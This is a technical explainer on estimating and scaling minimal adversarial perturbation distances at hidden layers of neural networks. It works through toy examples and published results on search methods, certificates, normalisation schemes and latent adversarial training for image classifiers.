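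A penalty method minimises a weighted sum of the perturbation's length and a term that is positive until the class flips. If the weight on the second term is too low, the class does not flip, and if it is too high, the perturbation is longer than necessary. The method therefore has to repeat the optimisation with different weights. Decoupling direction and norm (DDN) avoids this repetition by adjusting a limit on the perturbation's length during the optimisation, lowering the limit when the class flips and raising it when the class does not.

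Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2023), in *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks*, compared several of these methods on the inputs of four image classifiers. They also tested a line search along the gradient toward each rival class. The comparison covers only correctly classified images fairly close to the boundary. It gives the average L2 distance found by each method, with the best distance taken separately for each image:

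| Method | MNIST digits | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | Network evaluations per image (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line search | 1.467 | 0.385 | 0.483 | 1.667 | 17 per class |
| DeepFool | 1.526 | 0.318 | 0.346 | 1.516 | 3 per class |
| DDN | 1.287 | 0.281 | 0.338 | 1.343 | 1,000 |
| Penalty method | 1.198 | 0.261 | 0.289 | 1.262 | 50,609 |
| Best of DeepFool, DDN and penalty | 1.172 | 0.255 | 0.283 | 1.204 | – |

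DeepFool's average distance was 22% to 30% above the best distances found, which may themselves be above the true minimum. The penalty method came within about 5% of the best distances but needed tens of thousands of evaluations. The other methods still found smaller perturbations for some images, which is a reason to run more than one method and keep the smallest result for each image.

Brau and colleagues also tried a faster line search that follows only the gradient for the runner-up class. This raised the average distance from 1.667 to 2.221 on the traffic signs, which have 43 classes, but only from 0.483 to 0.508 on CIFAR-10, which has ten.

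### Bisection with projected gradient descent

Experimenters normally use PGD to test whether it can flip a classification with a perturbation no larger than a fixed budget. At a hidden layer, they repeatedly change the activations in the direction that lowers the logit gap. Whenever the total L2 change exceeds the budget, they scale it back to the budget.

Bisection uses these results to estimate the distance. In the toy network from the first section, the distance is 1.41. If the search starts with a range from 0 to 4, PGD succeeds with a budget of 2, fails with 1, succeeds with 1.5 and fails with 1.25, which puts the estimate between 1.25 and 1.5. Each further run halves the range, and after ten runs in total it is about 0.004 wide.

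Bisecting on the budget works for any norm for which the shrinking step is easy, and it can reuse existing attack software. But PGD can fail even when a flip exists within the budget. If this happens at 1.5, the bisection rules out every smaller budget and settles on a distance that is too large. The smallest budget at which PGD succeeds is therefore only an upper bound on the smallest distance that flips the classification.

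A successful run may also find a larger perturbation than necessary. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary give an example in which a fixed-budget attack with a limit of 0.5 flipped the classification with a change of 0.494, although the nearest tie was only 0.178 away. The straight line from the original image to the altered one crossed the boundary well before 0.494. Searching along that line for an earlier flip is therefore worthwhile after every success.

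The line can cross the boundary more than once, so an ordinary bisection may find a later crossing instead of the first. Brau and colleagues reduce this risk by repeatedly halving the initial range of their line search and starting from the shortest length that still flips the class. Another option is to test closely spaced points along the line, although this could still miss a very narrow crossing.

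### Upper bounds from searches and lower bounds from proofs

The size of any perturbation that flips the classification is an upper bound on the distance. A better search may lower that bound by finding a smaller perturbation. If a search finds no flip up to size 3, that is some evidence, but not proof, that the distance is above 3.

The proof that a lower bound requires is called a certificate. The simplest kind uses a Lipschitz constant, a number L such that a change of length r in the activations can never move the logit vector by more than Lr. The gap between two logits then changes by at most √2·Lr, so the distance is at least

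smallest logit gap / (√2·L).

In the toy network, L = 1 and the bound is 2/√2 = 1.41, which is exact. In a deeper network, a valid L is the product of the largest factors by which each layer in the back part can stretch a change. The resulting bound is usually too pessimistic, because the change that one layer stretches most may not produce the change that the next layer stretches most.

Estimating L from the gradient at one point does not prove a lower bound on the distance. In the example where the gradient is zero at a = 0, the estimate would be zero and the lower bound infinite, although the true distance is 2. Evans and Tanner use the same kind of bound for changes to weights. In one experiment they estimate L this way, so the resulting threshold is less certain than a true certificate.

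Verification software can give tighter bounds by tracking the range of values each later unit could take. But for ReLU networks, deciding whether any perturbation up to a given size changes the classification is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. Perturbing a later layer makes verification easier because less of the network remains to be checked.

The Taylor estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound, because it can be wrong in either direction. Brau and colleagues show when a related figure can provide both. Let t be the distance to the boundary along the gradient. The true distance d cannot exceed t, because the line ends at a real boundary point. They prove that, close enough to the boundary,

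t/ρ < d ≤ t,

where ρ is a number between √2 and 2. With ρ = 1.46, the value they recommend, a line search that reaches the boundary at 1.5 would imply that no perturbation smaller than about 1.03 can flip the class.

The distance that counts as close enough depends on how small the gradient becomes near the boundary and how sharply it changes. Nobody can calculate this distance exactly for an arbitrary network, so Brau and colleagues estimated it from test images, obtaining 0.59 for MNIST and 0.13 for CIFAR-10. They then attacked images within these distances, using perturbations no larger than t/ρ. None of the attacks succeeded on MNIST or the traffic signs, but a few did on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The proof also requires a smooth function, but a ReLU network has corners where its slope changes abruptly.

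In practice, t/ρ is a well-tested estimate of a lower bound. Within the estimated distances, it exceeded the smallest distance found for at most 0.54% of images in each dataset. CLEVER, which estimates a lower bound from gradients at random nearby points, exceeded it for 32% to 67% of images. The comparison put CLEVER at a disadvantage because Brau and colleagues ran it with 20 gradient evaluations instead of the recommended 512,000.

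### Exact changes when the back part is invertible

Evans and Tanner show how to calculate the exact change in a layer's values that produces a chosen set of logits. Their method requires the back part to be locally invertible, meaning that near a given point, each set of logits comes from only one set of layer values. Running the back part in reverse on the original and chosen logits gives two points in the layer. The required change is the difference between these points, which they call the pre-image difference.

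This change is exact for the chosen logits, but many other logits would also flip the classification. Suppose the back part outputs h₁ as the logit for class A and 0.1·h₂ as the logit for class B, and h = (3, 1). The logits are then 3 and 0.1. Evans and Tanner's experiment sets the target by moving the two logits toward each other by equal amounts, so here both become 1.55. Reaching that target requires activations of (1.55, 15.5), a change of length 14.6. But lowering h₁ while barely changing h₂ also ties the logits, and the last-layer formula gives a distance of only 2.89. To find the hidden-layer distance with their method, one would have to minimise the length of the change over every set of logits that ties the predicted class with its strongest rival.

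Invertibility is also a strong requirement. A layer that maps 512 units to ten logits produces the same logits for many different activations, and ReLU outputs zero for every negative input. Evans and Tanner handle ReLU and pooling layers by choosing one of the possible inputs, but this gives only an upper bound. For the language model Phi-2, they replace the inverse with a linear approximation and describe the result as a measure of sensitivity, not a formal certificate.

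### Checking a search

The first check is to run the back part of the network on the altered activations and confirm that the class changes. A Taylor estimate produces no altered activations to test, and Mouton's algorithm can stop just before the boundary. If the experimenter has to lengthen the perturbation to change the class, they should report the final length. They should apply any rounding or limits on the values before this test.

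The second check is to double the number of search steps. If this noticeably lowers the median distance, the search had not finished. The same is true if using smaller steps noticeably lowers it, as Mouton's tests show.

Restarts help when the search result depends on the starting point. The experimenter adds a small random change to h, runs the search again from there, and keeps the smallest perturbation found across runs, measured from h. Restarts are especially useful when the gradient at h is zero or close to it, but the random changes must be large enough to leave the flat region. In the earlier example with a zero gradient, a restart would help only if it moved a above 1.

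The search is also worth testing at the last hidden layer, where an exact formula gives the smallest perturbation if the activations have no limits. The two results should match for every example, and a mismatch points to a fault in the code or settings. Even if they match, the search may still fail at an earlier layer, where the boundary is curved.

### Comparing with random directions

A random-direction baseline shows how much the search shortens the perturbation by choosing its direction. The experimenter draws a random direction, moves the layer's activations along it both ways, and records the perturbation length at which the classification first changes.

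For a linear back part, a move in a random direction must typically be about √d times the smallest distance to change the classification. A move of length r at angle θ to the gradient changes the gap by r·‖∇g‖·cos θ, and in d dimensions cos θ is typically about 1/√d in size. With d = 4,096, the random move must be about 64 times as long. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. About a third of random directions reach a given rival class's boundary within 64 times the smallest distance, and about half within 95 times.

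A search that finds distances close to the random-direction baseline in such a layer has probably failed. A quicker version of the test adds random perturbations of the same length as the one the search found and counts how many change the class. With a linear back part and 4,096 units, a random perturbation of the minimum length almost never changes the class. If 2% of the random perturbations in the test change it, the length the search found is roughly 32 times the minimum.

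A curved boundary or many nearby rival classes can change these ratios, so a departure from √d does not prove an error. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) measured the distance from test images to the decision boundary along directions sampled within sets of chosen axes. For each set, it divided the greatest distance found by the greatest distance along the axes themselves. This ratio increased as axes were added, mostly over the first few, and was smaller for an adversarially trained network. These measurements show that the distance varies with direction, and that it varies differently in different networks, but they do not test the √d rule, which compares the distance along random directions with the shortest distance.

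## Putting distances on a comparable scale

A search at a hidden layer measures distance in units of that layer's activations, and the size of those units is arbitrary. Suppose someone multiplies the toy network's first-layer weights by 10 and divides its second-layer weights by 10. The input (3, 1) now produces activations of (30, 10), and the second layer still outputs the logits 3 and 1. Every other input also keeps its logits, so no prediction changes. But the gradient of the logit gap shrinks from (1, −1) to (0.1, −0.1), and the hidden-layer distance rises from 1.41 to 14.1.

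Jiang and colleagues point out that this rescaling works in any ReLU network, because multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. If the layer has biases, they must be multiplied by the same factor. The factor can differ between layers, so comparing raw distances at two layers of one network is no more reliable than comparing them across two networks. Input distances mostly avoid the problem because the dataset fixes the range of pixel values.

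Separately trained networks can also differ in scale without anyone rescaling them. Mouton gives the example of one network with activations from 0 to 1 and another with activations from 0 to 100. Some measures need a common scale even within one network. For example, *Improved Sample Complexities for Deep Networks and Robust Classification* (2019) defines an "all-layer margin", which allows perturbations to every hidden layer at once and so has to combine their sizes.

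The raw distance is still the right measure for some questions about a single deployed network. For example, if a communication link adds errors of up to 0.01 to each activation, an engineer needs the distance in those same units. But comparing networks or layers requires a unit that scales with the activations.

### Dividing by the total variance

Jiang and colleagues measure the variance of each unit's activation over the training data and add up the variances of all the units in the layer. The scaled distance is

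d / √ν, where ν = Var(h₁) + Var(h₂) + … + Var(hₙ).

The divisor √ν is the typical (root-mean-square) distance between an example's activation vector and the layer's average vector. A scaled distance of 0.2 means the smallest perturbation is a fifth as long as that typical distance.

Suppose both units in the toy network have a variance of 1. Then √ν is 1.41 and the scaled distance is 1.0. After the tenfold rescaling, each variance is 100, √ν is 14.1 and the scaled distance is still 1.0.

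Jiang and colleagues predicted the difference between training and test accuracy from distances with and without this scaling. For networks left out of the fit, scaling raised R² from 0.86 to 0.90 for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, from 0.74 to 0.81 for ResNets on CIFAR-10, and from 0.94 to 0.96 for ResNets on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Unscaled distances did nearly as well, perhaps because the networks in each group had similar designs and training, and so similar activation scales.

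Total-variance scaling fails when the units are rescaled by different factors. Multiplying only the first unit's activation by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged. The activations become (30, 1), and the logit gap, now written 0.1·h₁ − h₂, is still 2. The raw distance is 2/√1.01 ≈ 1.99. The variances are 100 and 1, so √ν is about 10.05 and the scaled distance falls from 1.0 to 0.198.

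If the factor is c instead of 10, the scaled distance is 2c/(1 + c²). This has a maximum of 1.0 at c = 1 and approaches zero as c becomes very large or very small, so changing c can make the same classifier appear almost arbitrarily fragile.

### Dividing by the k-variance

The total variance includes the differences between classes as well as those within them. Chuang, Mroueh and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Generalization with Optimal Transport*, use a divisor that measures only the spread within classes, the k-variance. To estimate it for one class:

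1. Draw two random sets of k examples from the class and compute their activation vectors.
2. Pair each vector in the first set with one in the second so that the total distance between partners is as small as possible.
3. Take the average distance between partners.

For a single unit with the sets {0, 4} and {1, 6}, the best pairing matches 0 with 1 and 4 with 6, giving an average distance of 1.5. The k-variance is the expected result over all such draws. The scaled distance is

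d / Σ p_c · V_k(c),

where V_k(c) is the k-variance of class c, p_c is the share of examples in that class, and the sum covers all classes.

Suppose two equally common classes form tight clusters around 0 and D on a single unit, with the boundary halfway between them. The distance to the boundary and √ν are both about D/2, so the total-variance-scaled distance stays near 1 however far apart the clusters are. The k-variance depends only on the width of the clusters, so the distance scaled by it grows with D. That scaled distance also grows if the clusters become tighter while the boundary stays fixed, so a high value doesn't by itself mean that the boundary is far away in absolute terms.

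In one test, Chuang and colleagues trained two networks to 100% accuracy on CIFAR-10 images, one with the true labels and one with random labels. The networks' test errors were 12.9% and 89.7%, respectively. Unscaled Taylor estimates at a hidden layer hardly distinguished the networks, but scaling the estimates by k-variance separated them.

A larger test on the PGDL benchmark allows a comparison with total variance. Chuang and colleagues scored how informative each network's median Taylor estimate was about its performance on new data, on a scale from 0 to 100. Averaging their scores over the benchmark's eight groups of networks gives:

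| Layer | Unscaled | Total variance | k-variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 11.6 | 17.3 | 17.4 |
| Eighth, or the deepest convolutional layer in shallower networks | 5.7 | 15.2 | 15.5 |

Scaling helped considerably, but the choice between the two divisors made almost no difference on average. Like the total variance, the k-variance is sensitive to the rescaling of a single unit, because that unit then dominates the distances between partners.

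The k-variance also depends on the number of examples, k. It falls as k rises because larger sets contain closer partners. Chuang and colleagues derive an upper limit on the k-variance that is proportional to k^(−1/D), where D is roughly the number of dimensions the activations occupy. Doubling k lowers this limit by 21% if D = 3 and by 7% if D = 10. Comparisons between networks should therefore use the same k.

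The total-variance formula from Jiang and colleagues is the better choice for calculating both versions. Chuang and colleagues write the divisor as √Var(‖h‖²), which is probably a slip in notation. That quantity grows a hundredfold when the activations grow tenfold, so dividing by it would not cancel the change of scale.

### Giving each unit its own scale

To cancel a separate factor for each unit, the experimenter can divide each unit's change by that unit's standard deviation, σᵢ, and measure the perturbation as

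√( (δ₁/σ₁)² + (δ₂/σ₂)² + … + (δₙ/σₙ)² ).

With a linear back part, the smallest perturbation then has size

logit gap / √( (σ₁g₁)² + (σ₂g₂)² + … + (σₙgₙ)² ),

where gᵢ is the rate at which the gap changes with unit i. In the toy network, this gives 1.41. Rescaling the first unit raises σ₁ from 1 to 10 and shrinks g₁ from 1 to 0.1, so their product stays the same and the distance is still 1.41.

Casper and colleagues give a reason for considering such a measure: the pixels of an image have comparable distributions of values, but hidden units may not. (They tried a normalised distance in latent adversarial training and saw no clear difference in the results.)

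Scaling each unit separately can change which boundary point is nearest, so it has to be part of the search. Total variance and k-variance each give one divisor for the whole layer, so an experimenter can apply them to distances already computed. In the original toy network, the nearest tie is at (2, 2). After the first unit is rescaled, the raw search ends at (29.8, 2.98), which corresponds to (2.98, 2.98) in the original network, and dividing the distance afterwards cannot recover (2, 2). The search should use hᵢ/σᵢ as its variables and multiply each by σᵢ before running the back part.

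A unit that outputs zero for every example has a standard deviation of zero, so dividing by it makes any change to the unit count as infinitely large. That may be acceptable when the distance is a proxy for robustness to altered inputs, since the unit's output never varied on the data, but it is a mistake when an attacker can set the unit to any value.

### Whitening

Whitening also takes account of correlations between units. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the layer's activations, it measures the perturbation as

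√(δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ),

also known as the Mahalanobis distance. When the units are uncorrelated, this is the same as dividing each change by the unit's standard deviation.

Suppose the toy network's two units each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. The perturbation (−1, +1) moves them in opposite directions, which rarely happens in the data. Whitening increases its size from 1.41 to 4.47.

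The whitened distance stays the same under any invertible linear change to the activations, provided that the next layer's weights undo the change. Such changes include rescaling one unit, rescaling all units and mixing units together.

The drawback of this generality is clearest at the last hidden layer. The back part is linear there, so the whitened distance to a tie with a given class equals the logit gap divided by √(gᵀΣg), where gᵀΣg is the variance of that gap over the dataset. The experimenter could therefore calculate the distance from the logits alone. At earlier layers, the back part's nonlinearity can make the distance differ from this calculation.

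Whitening also requires a lot of data. The covariance matrix for the 49,152-unit first layer of Jiang and colleagues' convolutional network has about 2.4 billion entries, while CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. In directions where the activations barely vary, a small error in the estimated variance can greatly change the result.

A common remedy is to add a constant λ to every unit's variance before inverting the covariance matrix. If λ is fixed, rescaling the activations changes the measure. If λ is a fixed share of the average variance, rescaling all units by the same factor leaves the measure unchanged, but rescaling a single unit still changes it.

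### Rotating a transformer's residual stream

A scaling method needs to be unaffected only by changes that leave the network's function the same, and those changes differ between layers. The ReLU acts on each unit separately, and rescaling a unit by a positive factor rescales its output by the same factor, which the next layer's weights can undo. A rotation mixes the units, so it would generally change which values the ReLU sets to zero.

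Most language models are transformers. A transformer has a running vector at each token, called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to this vector. Layers read the vector and write to it through weight matrices, so one can rotate everything they write and apply the reverse rotation wherever they read without changing the model's outputs.

Layers usually normalise the vector before using it, but this does not necessarily prevent the rotation. RMSNorm, a common version, divides the vector by the root-mean-square of its entries, and rotation does not change that value. It then multiplies each entry by a learned factor, but one can move these factors into the next weight matrix before rotating the vector.

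If we treat the toy network's two activations as a small residual stream, we can rotate them by 45 degrees without changing the model. The vector (3, 1) becomes (1.41, 2.83). The L2 distance to the boundary remains 1.41, but the L∞ distance rises from 1 to 1.41. If the original units had variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, the distance scaled by each unit's standard deviation would rise from 1.41 to 4.47.

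A measure for the residual stream should therefore not depend on the choice of axes. The L2 norm divided by √ν qualifies, because a rotation changes neither the length of a perturbation nor the total variance. The weakness of total variance at a ReLU layer also matters less here, because enlarging one entry of the stream changes the number RMSNorm divides all the others by, so shrinking the matching weights does not restore the original function.

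### Reporting a share of the activation norm

The simplest relative measure divides the length of the perturbation by the length of the activation vector, ‖δ‖/‖h‖. For the toy network, this is 1.41/3.16, or 45%. The measure requires no dataset and doesn't change under uniform rescaling or rotation, but rescaling only the first unit by 10 lowers it to 6.6%.

The result also depends on where the zero point lies. Suppose the toy network adds 100 to both activations. The gap h₁ − h₂ and the raw distance stay the same, but the perturbation is now 1% of the activation norm. This can occur in real networks where batch normalisation follows the cut, because it subtracts each unit's average and so removes any constant. More generally, if all the activation vectors in a layer share a large component, a perturbation can be small relative to the norm but large relative to the differences between examples.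 Methods based on variance avoid this problem because they measure differences from the average.

Dividing each distance by the example's own norm can also change the order of examples within a layer. An example with a distance of 2 and a norm of 10 gets 20%, while one with a distance of 3 and a norm of 30 gets 10%. Dividing every distance by the layer's average norm keeps the original order.

### Using input attacks as the unit

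The methods so far compare the perturbation with the layer's ordinary activations. *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* instead considers how far an attack on the input moves them. Its limit on the perturbation at layer l is

ε_l ∝ the mean of ‖F(x_adv) − F(x)‖∞ over the test images,

where F is the front part of the network and x_adv is the attacked version of image x. The paper uses these limits to attack different layers, an experiment that the next section describes. The same displacement can serve as a unit for distances.

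Suppose an attack changes the toy input from (3, 1) to (2.5, 1.5). The activations move by 0.5 in the L∞ norm, and the L∞ distance to the boundary is 1. The scaled distance is the ratio of that distance to the movement, which is 2 here. After the uniform tenfold rescaling, the movement is 5 and the distance is 10, so the scaled distance is still 2. If only the first unit grows tenfold, the movement is 5 and the distance is 1.82, so the scaled distance falls to 0.36.

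This unit makes the measurement depend on the front part of the network as well. If attacks of the same size move one network's activations half as far as another's, equal raw distances differ by a factor of two after scaling. Scaling is useful for questions about altered inputs, but it is misleading when an attacker can change the activations directly, because the front part then offers no protection.

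The result also depends on the attack method and its limit on the input change, so a report has to give both. If the displacement sets a perturbation budget, as in the formula above, the report should also give the constant of proportionality. The paper's training method recalculates the limit for each batch, so the budget can change as the network learns. *Learning to Perturb Hidden Representations for Generalizable Deep Learning* (2026) also trains with bounds that adapt to the layer, so a report should give the layer's bound with any perturbation size from that kind of study.

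### Layers of different width

Width affects the distance even when every unit has the same scale. Duplicating both units in the toy network and halving their outgoing weights leaves the logits unchanged but raises the raw L2 distance from 1.41 to 2. The total variance ν doubles, so the distance divided by √ν remains 1.0. The distance based on each unit's standard deviation rises from 1.41 to 2, unless the experimenter also divides it by the square root of the number of units.

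Wider layers may also contain units that have no effect on the network's output. Adding two such units to the original toy network, each with a variance of 1 and outgoing weights of zero, leaves the raw distance at 1.41 but raises √ν to 2, so the total-variance-scaled distance falls from 1.0 to 0.71. Dividing by the square root of the number of units causes the same fall. A correction that works for duplicated units therefore understates robustness when a layer has unused units, and real layers may contain both kinds.

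Mouton encountered a related problem in networks with one hidden layer trained on MNIST digits. As he widened the layer, the average input distance rose. The average hidden-layer distance fell when he divided it by √ν, but the unscaled distance stayed mostly constant above a certain width, and he attributed the fall to the scaling. In his convolutional networks for CIFAR-10, the scaled distances rose with width. A trend across networks of different widths is therefore more convincing if it also appears in the unscaled distances or under a second scaling method.

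### Choosing the data

All these methods, except the share of an example's own norm, take their unit from a set of examples. If those examples are unusually similar, the variances are small and the scaled distances are large. In the toy network, halving both standard deviations raises the total-variance-scaled distance from 1.0 to 2.0, although the classifier and the raw distance are unchanged.

Networks trained for the same task should therefore be compared using the same images. Comparisons between datasets are harder to interpret, because the data affect both the distance and its unit. Chuang and colleagues compared networks trained on three datasets, calculating the distances and the k-variance from each network's own data. The scaled distances were larger for MNIST, where the test error was 0.7%, than for CIFAR-10, where it was 12.9%. They took this as a sign of how hard each task is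 to learn, which is different from how robust a network is.

The variances may also differ between training and test images, because a network may separate the examples it was trained on more cleanly than new ones. A few extreme examples can inflate a variance, so it is worth recalculating the divisor on a second random sample. Publishing the raw distances and the examples used to calculate the divisor lets others rescale the distances with a different method.

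The table shows which changes leave each measure the same when the rest of the network compensates for them. The whitening row assumes that the covariance is known exactly and that the perturbation stays within the directions in which the activations vary.

| Measure | All units rescaled equally | One unit rescaled | Rotation | Constant added | Every unit duplicated | Idle units added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
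| Raw L2 distance | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| L2 distance divided by √ν | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| L2 distance divided by k-variance | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Each unit's standard deviation | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| The same, divided by √(number of units) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Whitening | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Share of the L2 activation norm | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
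| Input-attack displacement, L∞ | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Input-attack displacement, L2 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

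## What a perturbation means at an early layer and at a late one

A perturbation at a hidden layer tests only the part of the network after that layer, so distances found at different layers measure the robustness of different functions. For example, a search might give an image classifier a scaled distance of 0.3 at layer 2 and 0.6 at layer 12. These distances don't show that the network is twice as robust at layer 12, whatever unit they are measured in.

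### What remains of the network after the cut

In an image classifier, the first layers typically respond to simple features, such as edges and patches of colour, in small parts of the image. A perturbation there changes the features that later layers receive, and each of those layers can shrink or enlarge the change. A ReLU removes the change if its input is negative both with and without the perturbation. A layer enlarges the change if many small differences add up in its weighted sums instead of cancelling. Units near the output respond to combinations of features that separate the classes, and few layers remain to alter the effect of a perturbation there.

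At the last hidden layer, only a linear step remains, so the distance is exactly the logit gap divided by the length of the weight difference. For any one pair of classes, that length is the same for every image, so ranking images by distance gives the same order as ranking them by logit gap.

At the last hidden layer, with 512 units and ten classes, the gaps between the predicted class's score and those of its nine rivals depend on at most nine directions. Moving the activations any distance in the other 503 therefore leaves the classification unchanged. Earlier layers have no such fixed set of harmless directions, because the units that the ReLU switches off differ from image to image.

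*Learning to Perturb Hidden Representations for Generalizable Deep Learning* conjectures that perturbing an early layer resembles changing the input, while perturbing a late one resembles changing the logits. To improve accuracy on new images, the method adds the same vector to the activations of all training images in a class. The paper reports a CIFAR-100 error of 21.92% for a ResNet-110 trained this way, 0.73 percentage points lower than with a method that perturbs the logits.

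That result is weak evidence about depth. The perturbation goes in after the network's third stage, and in the standard ResNet-110 for CIFAR images only average pooling and a linear layer follow that stage. Adding a fixed vector there shifts the logits by a fixed amount, which the other method can do directly. The hidden layer therefore does not allow a wider range of logit changes, although the paper argues that it does. The improvement must have another cause, such as the different limits on the size of the perturbation.

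The paper also argues that early perturbations need tighter limits because more layers can amplify them. It multiplies the limit at layer l by β^(L−l), where L is the logit layer and β is below 1. With β = 0.8, the limit ten layers before the logits is about a tenth of the limit at the logits.

A perturbation at an early layer passes through more layers than one at a late layer, so it has more chances to grow, but it won't necessarily do so. For example, two consecutive layers might multiply a change by 0.2 and then by 3. A perturbation added before both layers would end up at 0.6 times its original size, while one added between them would triple. These factors also depend on the scale of the activations, which is arbitrary.

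### From a hidden-layer distance to an input distance

A hidden-layer distance limits how small the input distance can be, provided that the front part's largest stretching factor is known. This factor is its Lipschitz constant K, the smallest number for which

‖F(x + r) − F(x)‖ ≤ K‖r‖

for every input x and every change r. The smallest input change that makes two classes tie moves the activations to a point where the back part's logits tie. That move is at least as long as the hidden-layer distance and at most K times as long as the input change, so

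input distance ≥ hidden-layer distance / K.

The two distances and K must use the same norms, and any rescaling of the hidden-layer distance must also apply to K. The same argument applies to any two layers if K describes the layers between them. The exact distance at the last hidden layer can therefore give a lower bound on the distance at every earlier layer.

In the toy network from the first section, the front part copies positive inputs and K is 1. The hidden-layer distance for (3, 1) is 1.41, so the input distance must be at least 1.41, and in this case the two distances are equal.

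A second network is identical except that its first layer multiplies the first input by 10. Given (0.3, 1), it produces the same activations, (3, 1), and the same hidden-layer distance, 1.41. In terms of the input, its logit gap is 10x₁ − x₂, whose gradient (10, −1) has length 10.05. The input distance is therefore 2/10.05 ≈ 0.199, about a seventh of the first network's. This difference can't be found by examining the hidden layer and the back part, because they are the same in both networks.

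For the second network K is 10, so the bound is 1.41/10 = 0.141, below the true value of 0.199. The bound would be exact only if the front part stretched changes tenfold along (−1, +1), the direction of the smallest hidden-layer perturbation, but it stretches only the first activation that much. The smallest input change, about (−0.198, +0.020), moves the activations by (−1.98, +0.02). This move has length 1.98 and reaches the boundary at a different point from the smallest hidden-layer perturbation.

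In a deep network, the bound can become too weak to be useful. If each of ten layers stretches changes by at most a factor of 2, multiplying the factors gives K = 1,024. A hidden-layer distance of 5 after the tenth layer then guarantees only that the input distance is at least about 0.005. As with the back part's constant, the true K is usually smaller than this product but hard to calculate exactly.

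A local value of K helps because only inputs near x matter. If K holds for all input changes up to size r, no input change smaller than both r and the hidden-layer distance divided by K can flip the classification. A K estimated from a sample of changes does not guarantee this, because the sample may miss the direction that the front part stretches most.

### Accuracy under attack at different depths

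The Lipschitz link leaves open the possibility that a network withstands changes to its input while its later layers are fragile. Kumari, Singh and colleagues looked for this pattern in *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*. They used image classifiers for five datasets, all trained on adversarially altered inputs. Their CIFAR-10 network classified 87.25% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 95.01% for the same design with standard training.

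The tested layers were spread evenly from the input to the layer just before the logits. At each layer, PGD was used to search for an activation change that caused an error, and the share of images that the network still classified correctly was recorded. Each layer's perturbation was limited to an L∞ size proportional to how far an input attack moved that layer's activations.

On all the datasets, accuracy under attack was lower at the hidden layers than at the input. It generally fell with depth, then recovered over the last few layers. Kumari and colleagues call the recovery peculiar and do not explain it. Accuracy may recover because fewer layers remain to enlarge a perturbation.

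Their limit accounts for part of the drop from the input to the hidden layers. A successful input attack moves the activations to a point that the back part misclassifies. If no single activation moves by more than the limit, a hidden-layer attack can make the same move, as well as many that no input attack could. With a proportionality constant of 1 or more, the hidden-layer attack should therefore do at least as well on every image whose activations move no farther than average, unless its search fails.

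The extra freedom can be large. Suppose an input attack moves one of a layer's 1,000 activations by 0.5 and the rest by 0.05, which gives a perturbation of L2 length 1.66. A limit of 0.5 on every activation permits a perturbation of length 15.8, more than nine times as long. The ratio depends on the number of units and on how unevenly the input attack moves them, and both can vary with depth. The experiment is good evidence that input-based adversarial training leaves the back part vulnerable to perturbations of this size. It is weaker evidence that one hidden layer is more fragile than another, and it does not measure the smallest perturbation at any layer.

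Kumari and colleagues also estimated how much the whole network and its back parts amplify small changes. For each test image, they added noise at the relevant layer, divided the change in the output by the size of the noise, and kept the largest ratio. The average for the whole network was lower after adversarial training than after standard training, but the back parts showed no such pattern.

This would make sense if adversarial training mainly makes the front part shrink harmful changes before they reach the hidden layer. But it doesn't prove that, because the Lipschitz constant of the whole network can be far below the product of the constants for its two parts. The estimates are also likely to be too low, because random changes rarely point in the direction that alters the output most. And they describe the back part, so they can't serve as the K that links the hidden-layer and input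 distances.

### Training on hidden-layer perturbations

Kumari and colleagues next tried to strengthen the back part of the adversarially trained networks by briefly training them further on altered inputs and on altered activations at one layer. They called this method latent adversarial training. For CIFAR-10, it took two passes through the training images.

They compared the method with two alternatives that had the same amount of extra training. One used only altered inputs, and the other added random noise to the hidden layer instead of a worst-case perturbation. The table gives the percentage of test images that each network classified correctly when PGD attacked the input:

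| Dataset | Altered inputs only | With random hidden noise | With worst-case hidden perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 47.12 | 46.99 | 53.84 |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.72 | 22.44 | 27.03 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 54.58 | 54.69 | 60.23 |
| Restricted ImageNet (nine groups of classes) | 17.52 | 18.81 | 22.00 |
| MNIST | 93.75 | 93.59 | 94.21 |

On CIFAR-10, accuracy on unaltered images also rose slightly, from 87.27% to 87.80%. On Restricted ImageNet it fell from 91.83% to 89.86%.

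Random noise made little difference, so the improvement depended on choosing a harmful direction. A weak search for that direction was not enough either. When Kumari and colleagues altered the activations with a single gradient step, accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 reached only 48.83%.

The benefit also depended on the layer. On CIFAR-10, it grew with depth and then shrank over the later layers, roughly following the pattern of vulnerability in the first experiment. The table shows the best layer for each dataset, so it may overstate the method's benefit. But picking one of four layers at random for each training step still gave 53.50% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10.

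A later test with stronger attacks supported most of the improvement. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, introduced AutoAttack. It combines two improved versions of PGD, the FAB attack, and a random search that needs no gradients, and counts a network as failing on an image if any of the four attacks succeeds. AutoAttack lowered the reported accuracy by more than ten percentage points for 13 of the 49 networks in their main comparison.

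The fine-tuned CIFAR-10 network did much better than that. Its accuracy under attack fell to 49.12%, from the 53.04% that Kumari and colleagues had reported with a 100-step PGD attack. The accuracy of a network with the same design but ordinary adversarial training fell from 47.04% to 44.04%. The fine-tuned network still led by about five points, down from six. This lead only roughly measures the benefit of fine-tuning, because the second network was not the control from the original experiment.

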